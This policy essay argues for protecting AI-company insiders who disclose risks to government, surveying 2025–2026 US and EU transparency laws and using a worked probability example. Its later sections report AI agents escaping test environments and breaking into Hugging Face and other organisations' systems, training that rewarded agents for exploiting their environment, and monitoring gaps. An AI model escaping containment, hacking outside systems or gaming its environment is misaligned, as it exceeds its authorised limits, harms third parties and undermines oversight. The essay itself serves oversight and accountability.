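# Insider disclosures as a source of government knowledge about AI risks: the case for and against protecting them

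## The argument that governments need information from insiders

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Writers on AI policy call them frontier developers. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) used "frontier" for highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Their examples included a model that lets a non-expert make a biological weapon and one that evades human control by deception. They chose the word "could" because nobody can reliably predict which models will have such abilities. They conceded that the definition was too imprecise for a statute. Lawmakers have since set thresholds based on the computing power used in training, the company's revenue, or both.

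An insider is a current or former employee, contractor or adviser who learned something through work at an AI company. An insider disclosure is the act of passing on non-public information about a danger or wrongdoing to anyone inside or outside the company. The everyday word, whistleblowing, means nearly the same thing. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers and found that at least 90% had worked for the organisation they reported. One of the few exceptions was Harry Markopolos, the outside analyst who warned regulators about Bernard Madoff's fraud.

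Employers sometimes retaliate against people who make disclosures. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists the forms of retaliation that a proposed federal law would forbid: discharge, demotion, suspension, threats, blacklisting and harassment. AI companies have further leverage because much of their employees' pay comes as shares, which staff can often sell only when the company arranges a sale (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). It can be very hard to establish whether a particular dismissal was retaliation. Sayidali et al. describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies.

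A disclosure is protected if the law forbids retaliation for it. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that this protection mostly works after retaliation has happened, when the employee sues or complains to an agency and may win money or the old job back. Such a law does not require anyone to report.

### Who hears the disclosure

Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, distinguish three recipients of insider disclosures. An insider can tell the company, which may then fix the problem early and without publicity; tell a government body, such as the industry's regulator; or go public, usually through the press. Wilson and colleagues count any disclosure outside the company and the relevant government bodies as public, so even a confidential disclosure to a campaign group qualifies.

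Real cases run these together. Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave tens of thousands of pages of internal documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission (the SEC, which regulates US financial markets), to Congress and to the *Wall Street Journal*. There is also a usual order. In Beri and Baker's sample half of the whistleblowers first reported to somebody outside the organisation, but more than 80% had gone outside by their last report. (The sample consists of famous cases, which probably inflates both figures.)

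This argument concerns reports that insiders make directly to the government. A report to a manager reaches the government only if somebody passes it on, while one to a newspaper also reaches competitors and anyone who might want to misuse the information.

### The seven premises

This section uses "information gap" to mean the difference between what a developer knows about its systems and what the government knows about them. The argument is that the law should protect insider disclosures because they narrow this gap. Its seven premises come from various authors, none of whom sets out the full argument.

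1. Governments need facts about frontier AI that they do not get. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the field, names some of them: the contents of a model's training data, the safety problems that its developers ran into while building it, and its results on the company's own tests.
2. Employees hold some of those facts. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, go further and argue that often only the people who helped create a model will have the information and expertise to identify its risks.
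3. Protection leads more employees to pass them on. Fear of retaliation keeps people quiet, on this view, and a legal ban both reduces the fear and signals that the government values such reports.
4. The facts worth having include dangers that break no law. Legislatures have written few rules for AI development, so a company may run a grave risk quite lawfully.
5. Government is a fit recipient. Officials can hold sensitive information securely enough, and will use it responsibly enough, that telling them does more good than harm.
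6. Government can sort what insiders report and act on it. An agency needs people who can tell a serious warning from a mistaken one, and some power to respond.
7. No less costly source would do as well. Governments could also learn about risks from safety tests before release, outside audits, registration and reporting duties, or records of accidents.

The fourth premise matters more than it may seem to, because California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, already forbids employers to punish staff for reporting a violation of any law to a government agency or within the company. In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) argued that a new statute covering only reports of lawbreaking by AI companies would probably be redundant there. If every danger worth hearing about involved breaking the law, the argument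 would therefore support little new legislation in California.

The two premises about government's fitness and ability are also easy to skip, because protecting insiders doesn't ensure that government uses their reports. Even a law that succeeds in bringing reports forward can leave the public no safer if nobody reads them. Bullock and Arnold suggested in the same comments that handling the information properly might be even more important than protecting the people who bring it.

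Bullock and Arnold expect insiders to remain a key source of information however good the government's other powers become, though this is not an argument for replacing auditors with them. They regard a ban on retaliation as a very light burden, since a company can comply simply by not punishing people who disclose. If the burden is that light, insiders need only supply something that other sources would miss to justify protecting them. Someone who thought disclosures did serious harm, through leaked secrets or false alarms, could reasonably expect insiders to contribute more than that.

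### Three other reasons to protect insiders

People support whistleblower laws for reasons unrelated to an information gap, and those reasons lead to different laws. A hypothetical case from Bullock and Arnold's *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, with an ending added, shows this. A company trains a model that outperforms its competitors' models. A routine safety test shows that users who get round the model's safeguards could have it plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure. In a hurry to release the model, the company adds protections that its own staff think attackers can easily circumvent, and publicly misrepresents the test results. An employee reports the results in confidence to a government agency. The company finds out and fires her.

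A lawmaker who mainly wants to enforce existing law must first ask whether the company broke any. Bullock and Arnold think this is highly uncertain, because a creative prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster but would be unlikely to find one beforehand. If the company broke no law, this lawmaker has no reason to protect the insider. The resulting statute would cover reports of illegal conduct and send them to whichever agency prosecutes it. It might also pay for them. Beri and Baker, who present whistleblowing chiefly as a way to uncover noncompliance, recommend giving AI whistleblowers a percentage of the penalty, perhaps similar to the 10–30% that the SEC pays. The European Commission's online tool of November 2025, which Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* describes, similarly focuses on lawbreaking and takes anonymous reports of suspected violations of the EU's AI Act.

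Fairness to employees leads to a different answer, because it depends on the wrong the company did to an employee, whether or not the agency learned anything from her. If the company had already filed the same test results with the agency, her report would have added nothing to what the government knew, but firing her for it would still be unfair. A lawmaker concerned with fairness would concentrate on restoring what the employee lost, including any shares. Sayidali and her co-authors write in this spirit that people who notice trouble first should not have to choose "between their conscience and their savings".

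Another argument is the public's right to know. The people whose hospitals and water supply depend on that infrastructure arguably have a right to be told about the model themselves, and a confidential report would not tell them. A law based on this right would protect the employee if she went to a newspaper. The employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who signed an open letter in 2024 asked for something close to this, a "right to warn".

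A lawmaker concerned with the information gap would protect the employee in the original story whether or not anyone had broken the law, but could limit protection to disclosures made to a government agency. Publication adds little to what the government knows, and it carries risks of its own. The Institute for Law & AI warns that public details of a dangerous capability could help hostile states or criminals reproduce it, and that a law covering every disclosure would let companies obtain rivals' secrets by hiring their staff. The law would cover a broad range of subjects and protect contractors as well as employees, since contractors also have relevant information. It would require only a reasonable belief, meaning good grounds even if the insider turns out to be wrong, because an agency can check a warning only if it receives it. It would also set up an office with the expertise to check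 these warnings.

Taken strictly, this reasoning gives no grounds for protecting an insider who reports what the agency already knows. A sensible law would protect that person anyway, because an employee deciding whether to speak cannot know what the agency has already learned.

### Who has made the argument

The idea predates the debate about frontier models. Katyal (2018), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, considered whistleblower protection as a way to address secrecy about algorithms, though she was concerned with discrimination and bias rather than catastrophe. She credited Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin, who had suggested researching whether such protections could help prevent the misuse of AI.

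Bloch-Wehba (2023), in *Can Whistleblowing Save Tech?*, made this argument about technology companies generally. She wrote that they guard information with trade secrecy claims, broad nondisclosure agreements and surveillance of their own staff, so leaks reveal problems that regulators and lawmakers would otherwise hardly see. She wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers, both to support law enforcement and to help officials make informed decisions about emerging risks. But she cautioned that lawmakers who act only on whistleblowing may neglect problems that have not yet caused a scandal. Drawing on scholarship on Congress, she compared whistleblowing to a fire alarm and regular inspection to a police patrol.

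*Frontier AI Regulation*, whose 24 authors included Brundage and Avin, briefly applied the idea to frontier models later in 2023. Anderljung and colleagues proposed three building blocks for regulation: safety standards, visibility for regulators, and ways to ensure compliance. On visibility, they argued that regulators who do not understand an industry may aim at the wrong targets, choose ineffective rules or cause unintended harm. They listed four complementary ways to get information. Companies could volunteer it, regulators could demand it, regulators or third parties could audit the companies, and governments could protect individuals who disclose "safety-critical information to relevant government authorities". For the last, they cited Katyal's article and a then-forthcoming one by Bloch-Wehba. They did not rank the four or say how much insiders would add to the other three.

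Bullock and Arnold, two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, put the point more directly in their comments of April 2025. They wrote that whistleblower protections "facilitate government access to vital information about risks". In the same sentence they said that such laws also protect employees who act in good faith and enable effective law enforcement, so it contains three of the four rationales. The rest of the document focuses more on information. They asked California to protect reports of serious danger where no law or company policy forbids the conduct, and to consider a secure hotline or office for receiving them. Without one, they expected there to be no clear chain of command for passing a warning to the people able to act on it. Since nobody knows what risks future systems will pose, they also thought it worth building the office in advance so that the government could react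 quickly to new information.

By June the argument had reached Congress. Senator Chuck Grassley, the lead sponsor of a federal AI whistleblower bill, called whistleblowers "one of the best ways to ensure Congress keeps pace" with the industry, in a statement published by the Office of Senator Coons (2025). In his version of the argument, the information goes to legislators, who need facts to write laws, rather than to regulators applying them.

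*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Bullock and Arnold had commented on, appeared in its final form on 17 June 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for it in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a contested AI safety bill. The report endorsed no particular legislation, but it named whistleblower protections as a key instrument of transparency and gave them a section. It argued that government can use information about what developers do when it buys AI systems, designs policy and decides where to direct its limited enforcement resources. These are reasons for transparency in general, but most of what outsiders learn about developers' practices comes from what developers choose to disclose, and information from insiders is an exception.

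The section mainly lists design questions, such as which channels reports should go through and whether the law should cover contractors, which would strengthen accountability but cost companies more. Bommasani and colleagues observed that existing laws mostly protect reports of illegal acts, while a company might release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. They suggested that policymakers consider broader protection, drawing on the idea of good-faith reporting in cybersecurity. Bullock and Arnold had objected to the draft's mention of company policies, arguing that a law that depended on such policies would discourage companies from adopting strict ones, but the final version kept the mention. Bommasani and colleagues deliberately left out enforcement and nondisclosure agreements, though they called both essential to consider when designing whistleblower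 policy.

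## What governments cannot see of frontier AI development

Governments can learn a fair amount about the AI models that companies sell and much less about the ones that companies keep for their own use. A regulator might want to know which models exist, what they can do, what the company's tests showed, what has gone wrong, how staff use the models internally, and how managers decided to release them. Governments know more about some of these things than others.

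Researchers were drawing up lists like this before most of the current laws existed. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers tell governments about current and planned training runs, safety test results, accidents and near misses, evidence of dangerous abilities, and failures of their own procedures. Only governments would receive details of training. Information about risks and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that filed reports themselves. Kolt and colleagues wrote that regulators had often been caught off guard, and that early drafts of the EU's AI Act had not dealt with foundation models at all.

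The United States already had a reporting duty at the time. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to tell the federal government about their training activities, who held a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The order initially covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on genetic sequences. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. The federal arrangements of 2026 are voluntary, so the binding American duties now come from the states.

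### California's law and the evidence dilemma

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It places the most duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a transparency report summarising their risk assessments and the results. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services reports of critical safety incidents and confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

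*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) described these measures as "evidence-generating". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains why lawmakers would want that. AI changes so fast that an early law may lock in measures that do not work, but delay may leave the public exposed to serious harm. The report calls this an evidence dilemma. SB 53 lets lawmakers act early while leaving most questions open. Companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies check what the companies say, and legislators use the evidence to write better laws later.

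So far the law has provided better for trusting developers than for verifying their compliance. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, objected that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions of the California Attorney General". Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, also found no independent means of verification in SB 53 or in New York's similar law, the RAISE Act. California has since begun to build one. September laws create a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

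SB 53 also leaves much to the developer's judgement. Each company writes its own criteria for when it has changed a model enough to require new disclosures. It can black out parts of what it publishes to protect trade secrets or security if it describes and justifies the cuts. Internal-use summaries are due every three months by default, but a company may propose another reasonable schedule. A developer must review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither California's law nor New York's defines that word. It could refer to hours of use, the number of staff, or how far the company relies on the results.

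### Which models exist

Kwon and Casper write about internal deployment, a company's use of a model for its own work before or without public release. They argue that ordinary regulation fails here at the first step, which is to establish that the law covers an activity. A regulator normally does this before demanding documents from the company, comparing them with the rules and penalising any breach. To establish that the law covers an AI model, officials need to know how much computing power went into it, what it can do, what the company uses it for and whether the company has deployed it at all.

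Governments can learn some of what they need to know about a released model from customers, journalists, academics and competitors. When a company keeps a model internal, these outsiders have no access to it, so the company is the only source. But officials cannot legally require the company to provide information until they have shown that the law applies, and they need that information to show it.

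The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill of September 2025, shows how governments' limited view of AI development could defeat even a strong law. The bill would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but officials could use that power only if they already knew whom to ask. Its ban on non-compliant deployment applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could run a highly capable internal system for years, in breach of its duties under the bill, and that nobody would detect it without a whistleblower or an eventual release. They do not think insiders solve the problem, however, because an employee must notice that something is wrong, understand why a regulator would care, and accept a risk to her career.

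New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement with an office of the state's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, and to renew the statement every two years. The state will therefore have a list of the companies it regulates. California's SB 53 has no such register, so officials there must work out for themselves which companies the law covers.

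A register of frontier developers has limited value because there are few of them and the largest are well known. It is most useful for identifying a company that officials might overlook, such as a well-funded start-up with no product on sale. The harder problem is finding out what systems a developer runs internally and how capable they are, which the New York filing does not reveal. New York's law also covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state.

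### Thresholds based on computing power

Legislators chose computing power as the test for which models a law covers because a company can measure it before anybody knows what a model can do. But it is only a rough guide to ability, so a law that relies on it can miss a capable model.

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A large developer that has trained one model above this threshold remains subject to the law when it trains smaller ones, and must still publish a framework. But the duties to publish a report before release, summarise the risks of internal use and report incidents all concern frontier models, and on a strict reading none of them applies to a smaller model, however capable. A company that never crossed the threshold would have no duties under these provisions, even if its models matched its rivals' best.

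Building a capable model below California's threshold of 10^26 operations is likely to become easier, because better algorithms let a developer do more with the same computing power. The EU is less exposed to this problem, at least for now, because its AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions each year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

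Officials may also not know whether a model exceeds the computing threshold. Unless the developer discloses how much computing power it used, they must rely on outside estimates, and an estimate that was too high could lead them to think SB 53 covered a model when it did not. This is an example of the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe, because whether a duty applies depends on a number that the developer knows but outsiders have to estimate.

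### What models can do and what the tests showed

Officials are best informed about the abilities of released models, because they can use the models themselves, read the developers' reports and follow the work of academic testers. The European Commission's AI Office gets more information than the public does. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a developer that places one of the riskiest models on the market must send the Office a detailed report that describes the model's capabilities and includes test results. For a model that stays inside the company, European officials mainly see a high-level description of the company's procedures, called a framework.

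The American state laws require summaries of risk assessments but not the underlying data, methods or raw logs, which limits what officials can check. Suppose a company writes that its model stayed below the danger threshold for helping to make biological weapons. That could be accurate even if the testers spent only two days on the problem, or used a version of the model that refused most of their questions. A reader of the summary could not tell such a test from a thorough one with the same result.

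Under an arrangement that began in 2026, federal testers can examine some models directly before release. This testing gives better evidence of a model's abilities than any summary, but developers decide whether to take part.

### What has gone wrong

California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law sets the ordinary deadline at 72 hours. The reports can be brief. According to the statutory text on Counsel Stack, a California report must include the date, why the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use.

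The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. As enacted in 2025, SB 53 counts loss of control over a model or theft of its weights as an incident only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. It also covers catastrophic harm, and cases where a model deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A model that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone may well fall outside all of these categories. The EU's code is broader here because it requires developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches even if they never release the model.

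Such break-ins happened repeatedly in 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by Koch (2026) with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, says that OpenAI acknowledged its agents' breach of the AI platform Hugging Face only after the victim had announced it. They write that the company kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it, and refused to tell members of Congress about others. Websites of US government agencies were among the targets. All three writers have worked at an AI lab or help whistleblowers,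 and they chose examples that suit their argument. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded the delay: "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

Nobody outside the state government can say how many incidents developers have reported to California. The Office of Emergency Services must report to the legislature each year on the incidents it has reviewed. An official state listing, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives the first due date as 1 January 2027 and shows no earlier report. Until then, there is no official count to compare with the incidents in the press. Even a low count would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that few serious incidents occurred, that the definition excluded most of them, or that companies failed to report them. Ziosi and her co-authors say California still needs to ensure it receives enough information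 about serious incidents, and they treat sorting the reports as an open problem for the state.

### Internal use and decisions to release

Officials know least about what happens inside AI companies. Developers have good reasons to use their best models internally first, and some of those models have fewer restrictions than any that customers can use. Researchers sometimes work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to read the company's private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. Kwon and Casper point out that internal models help build the next generation, so decisions that no outsider can examine affect which models the public gets later and how soon.

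The quarterly summaries under SB 53 are an American government's main source of information about frontier AI development, but they are limited. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then changes daily through February, with further training and access to new tools. Each change is minor by the company's own criteria, so none triggers a disclosure. By March the system may be much more capable than it was when assessed. The next summary then describes it at a single moment, without the underlying data. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where federal inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

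Few people see even the summaries, because the statute tells the Office of Emergency Services to limit access to staff with "a specific need to know". This is a sensible precaution against leaks, but it prevents legislators and outside experts from routinely using the summaries to judge whether the law is working.

Governments learn even less about why a company released a particular model. A developer's framework must explain how the developer reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model. Officials can therefore learn the procedure without learning whether managers followed it, who objected, what deadline they faced, or which warnings they rejected. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the *New York Times* reported on 29 September 2026 that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before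 the company's models began hacking outside systems. The reports that SB 53 requires would not ordinarily contain that kind of information.

### The federal position at the end of 2026

An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up the voluntary arrangement for testing. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, it asks developers to give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners, after officials had considered 90 days. The order does not require companies to submit models, and it expressly rules out its use to create a licensing system. The summary adds that taking part may be close to compulsory in practice, because a company that stays out risks harm to its reputation and national security scrutiny.

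Most details of these reviews are secret. In early August the White House said it had finished the framework for them but would not say what was in it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies both the tests of models' hacking abilities and the threshold that determines which models the process covers. The framework itself is not classified, but an official said that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

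Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes parts of the framework, based on accounts from people briefed on it. The framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer does not publish, that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define those abilities or risks. Various officials would share the review, with no single office in charge. The White House reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, rather than early versions. That makes sense for judging a product, but by then the company may have been using the model for months. A model it never planned to release would not be reviewed at all.

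CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to release it so that Congress, which was then considering its own rules, could see what it was supposed to write into law. The information gap therefore exists within the government as well, since three companies had seen a draft that the legislators' allies were still asking the White House to publish. There is also some doubt about who directs the testing. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the White House had asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre, an independent division now called CAISSI, to report informally to a White House office.

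On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). Under its four layers of control, companies should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee it all. The teams and auditors report to that committee. In Mascellino's description of the accord, none of the four layers involves reporting to the government.

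Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The accord creates no legal duty, though it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu.

OpenAI had asked for something firmer three weeks earlier. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists its requests, which include clear rules for reporting incidents, independent assessment, and prompt written notice when a model bypasses security controls. She warns that companies usually ask for regulation in a form that suits them. The request is still useful evidence, because OpenAI has little reason to exaggerate what the government is missing.

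### Too little information or too little expertise

Even if most of this is true, governments may not be short of information. Developers published a good deal before any law required it. Kolt and colleagues observed in 2024 that the makers of GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 2 and Gemini already reported some of the information that Kolt and colleagues wanted reported. Companies now also publish frameworks and transparency reports, several have disclosed embarrassing incidents, and federal testers can examine important models before the public does. On this view, officials already have more material than they can use and need people who understand it, so more reports from insiders would only add to the backlog.

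Kolt and colleagues listed technical competence among the things a government needs before reporting can do any good, and described the whole set as a new "muscle" that would take significant time and talent to build. California has the same difficulty. Ziosi and her co-authors want the state to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, but it has to compete with AI companies for experts. One co-author of their report has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, while another went to Anthropic and a member of the advisory group went to OpenAI.

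The objection is strongest for what released models can do. The government has these models or can get them, and better testers would probably learn more from them than from a longer report. The objection is much weaker for the other kinds of information. Even skilled testers cannot learn from a finished model that the company used an earlier version on its own systems all spring, or that a manager shortened the tests to meet a launch date. Expertise would help officials ask about such things, but somebody at the company would still have to answer. Some of the answers would take little expertise to understand. An official with no training in machine learning can understand why it matters that a company skipped a test it had publicly promised to run.

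## What employees know that company reports leave out

Managers decide what goes into a company's reports, and they have reasons to leave out whatever embarrasses them. The argument's second premise is that employees know some of what is left out, and this modest claim is almost certainly true. It is harder to say how useful those facts are to a government that cannot easily check them.

Published test results seldom show how rushed the testers were. *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (Press Herald, 2024) summarises the *Washington Post*'s finding that OpenAI's leaders rushed GPT-4o through its safety tests to meet a May 2024 launch date, despite employees' worries about the schedule. A spokesperson replied that the company "didn't cut corners", but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Both accounts could be accurate, because a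 company can run every test on its list and still leave the testers no time to look into odd results. Its list of completed tests would then be truthful, but outsiders would hear about the rush only from the testers.

Employees also know which warnings managers overruled. Demand Progress' *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), a press release from an advocacy group, cites a Reuters report that Meta staff had warned that the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had rejected parental controls for the company's chatbots. Users could see that the controls were missing, but only an insider could say that Zuckerberg had rejected them.

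Employees are well placed to notice when a company's daily practice differs from its published policy. According to five people quoted in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), OpenAI employees were raising security concerns before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and took them to the company's leaders and board. One complaint was that anyone with access to the company's code could read the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. An engineer could discover this by opening a few files, but an outsider could not discover it by reading a policy on access controls. OpenAI says that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict controls, and that the main store does not contain the models' weights.

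Sometimes outsiders do not know there is anything to ask about. In 2023 a hacker got into a forum where OpenAI's employees discussed the company's technology. The company told its staff but not the public, according to GZERO Media's *Oh btw, OpenAI got hacked and didn't tell us*. Newser's *OpenAI kept mum after hacker stole its secrets* adds that the company did not tell federal law enforcement either, because it believed the hacker was a private individual and had taken no customer data. The *New York Times* revealed the breach more than a year later. A legal duty to report incidents would help, but only with the kinds of incident that lawmakers had thought to define. Christopher Wylie's account of how Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles is an older example from outside AI development. According to Katyal's *Private Accountability in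 the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a string of federal inquiries began only after Wylie came forward.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About a week later, after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion, OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible.

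On 10 August Representative Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat, and 28 other members of Congress sent OpenAI 23 questions about the breach. In the sixth, they asked whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it that such an incident might happen and, if so, how the company had responded.

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August and replied to the lawmakers on 31 August. The report was fairly candid. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI admitted it had missed or failed to act on. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team had seen models reaching the open internet in late May, and that an alert in June did not stop the tests. OpenAI also conceded that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.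 But it had not published the instructions its researchers gave the agents, as Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply to Congress insufficient and listed nine matters it left open, including how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission, whether some earlier tests had run with monitoring systems disconnected, as news reports suggested, and whether the company had told any government agency about the breach. The list, which he did not present as complete, left out the question about earlier warnings. The omission is understandable, because nobody had yet reported that there were any warnings, and a missing answer about them would have been easy to overlook.

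An insider's remark can give officials a good reason to ask a company for specific information. *Time* quoted an OpenAI staff member as saying, without giving details, that inside the company "related incidents have been happening for a while". Senator Blumenthal (2026) quoted the remark in a letter to Sam Altman on 9 September and asked for a list of every incident in which the company's agents had escaped containment and done something unauthorised.

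Casar and nineteen other House Democrats raised the earlier warnings in a third letter to OpenAI, sent on 29 October. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the letter, which also asks about OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers. Citing the *New York Times*, the lawmakers wrote that two employees had told executives months before the breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. According to the lawmakers, OpenAI's reply of 31 August mentioned none of this.

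If the account is right, it changes the explanation of the breach. An official who knew only about the missed alerts might conclude that OpenAI needed better alarms and more people to watch them. An official who also knew about the executives' answer would ask who at the company had the authority to delay a test, and whether that person also had to meet a launch date.

The public evidence for the warnings is second-hand, because the lawmakers relied on a newspaper. The two employees' exact words matter, since "we should monitor this better" is a weaker warning than "this model could break into other companies". Staff at a large company also raise many concerns, and outsiders tend to hear about those that came before a disaster. The omission doesn't prove that OpenAI hid anything, because whoever drafted the reply may not have known about the conversation. But some evidence suggests that the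 two employees had found a real weakness. Constantin reports that when OpenAI replayed the events with its new monitors, they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. That test somewhat overstates how well the monitors work, because by then the company knew what the attack had looked like.

The two employees complained to their executives, and Congress learned of the complaint only after the breach, through the press. If an agency had heard the complaint when they made it, officials could have asked OpenAI how it monitored models in testing, while there was still time to improve the monitoring.

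Other companies leave questions unanswered too. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), Representative Casar complained that Anthropic had not said how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised limits, or whether the company had told any government body. Staff who run those models could probably answer at least part of that. Most public examples concern OpenAI, but this may only be because more of its employees have talked to reporters.

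### What an official can learn from a report, or from silence

Insiders could add a lot to a company's own account, because a clean report is weak evidence when companies usually conceal serious problems. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a company has a serious problem. A company with a problem conceals it 80% of the time, and a company without one always files a clean report. Among 1,000 such companies, 100 have a problem and 80 of those conceal it, so the regulator receives 980 clean reports, 80 of them false. A company with a clean report therefore has an 8.2% chance of having a problem, hardly lower than the regulator's initial estimate of 10%.

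Now suppose the law protects insiders, and they report half of the 80 concealed problems and raise false alarms at 2% of the 900 healthy companies. The regulator receives 40 correct reports and 18 false alarms, so a report raises its estimate of the chance that a company is concealing a problem to 69%. Insiders say nothing at the other 922 companies, 40 of which are concealing a problem, so silence lowers the estimate to 4.3%.

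The regulator would also know where to send inspectors. If inspectors recognised every problem they saw, they would find 40 by visiting the 58 companies, compared with about five by visiting 58 picked at random from the 980.

If every company gags its insiders completely, they are silent whether or not there is a problem, so the regulator learns nothing from their silence and the estimate stays at 8.2%. Suppose instead that fear suppresses nine in ten accurate reports and nine in ten false alarms. A report that gets through is as credible as before and still raises the estimate to 69%, but silence now lowers it only to 7.8%, so it provides little of the reassurance it once did. Gagging also hurts honest companies, because outsiders have more reason to believe a clean report if staff are free to contradict it.

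Nobody has measured these rates for AI companies, so the results only illustrate the reasoning. The table changes one assumption at a time and gives the regulator's estimate at each stage.

| Assumption changed | After a clean company report | If an insider then reports a problem | If insiders stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2% | 69% | 4.3% |
| False alarms at 10% of healthy companies, up from 2% | 8.2% | 31% | 4.7% |
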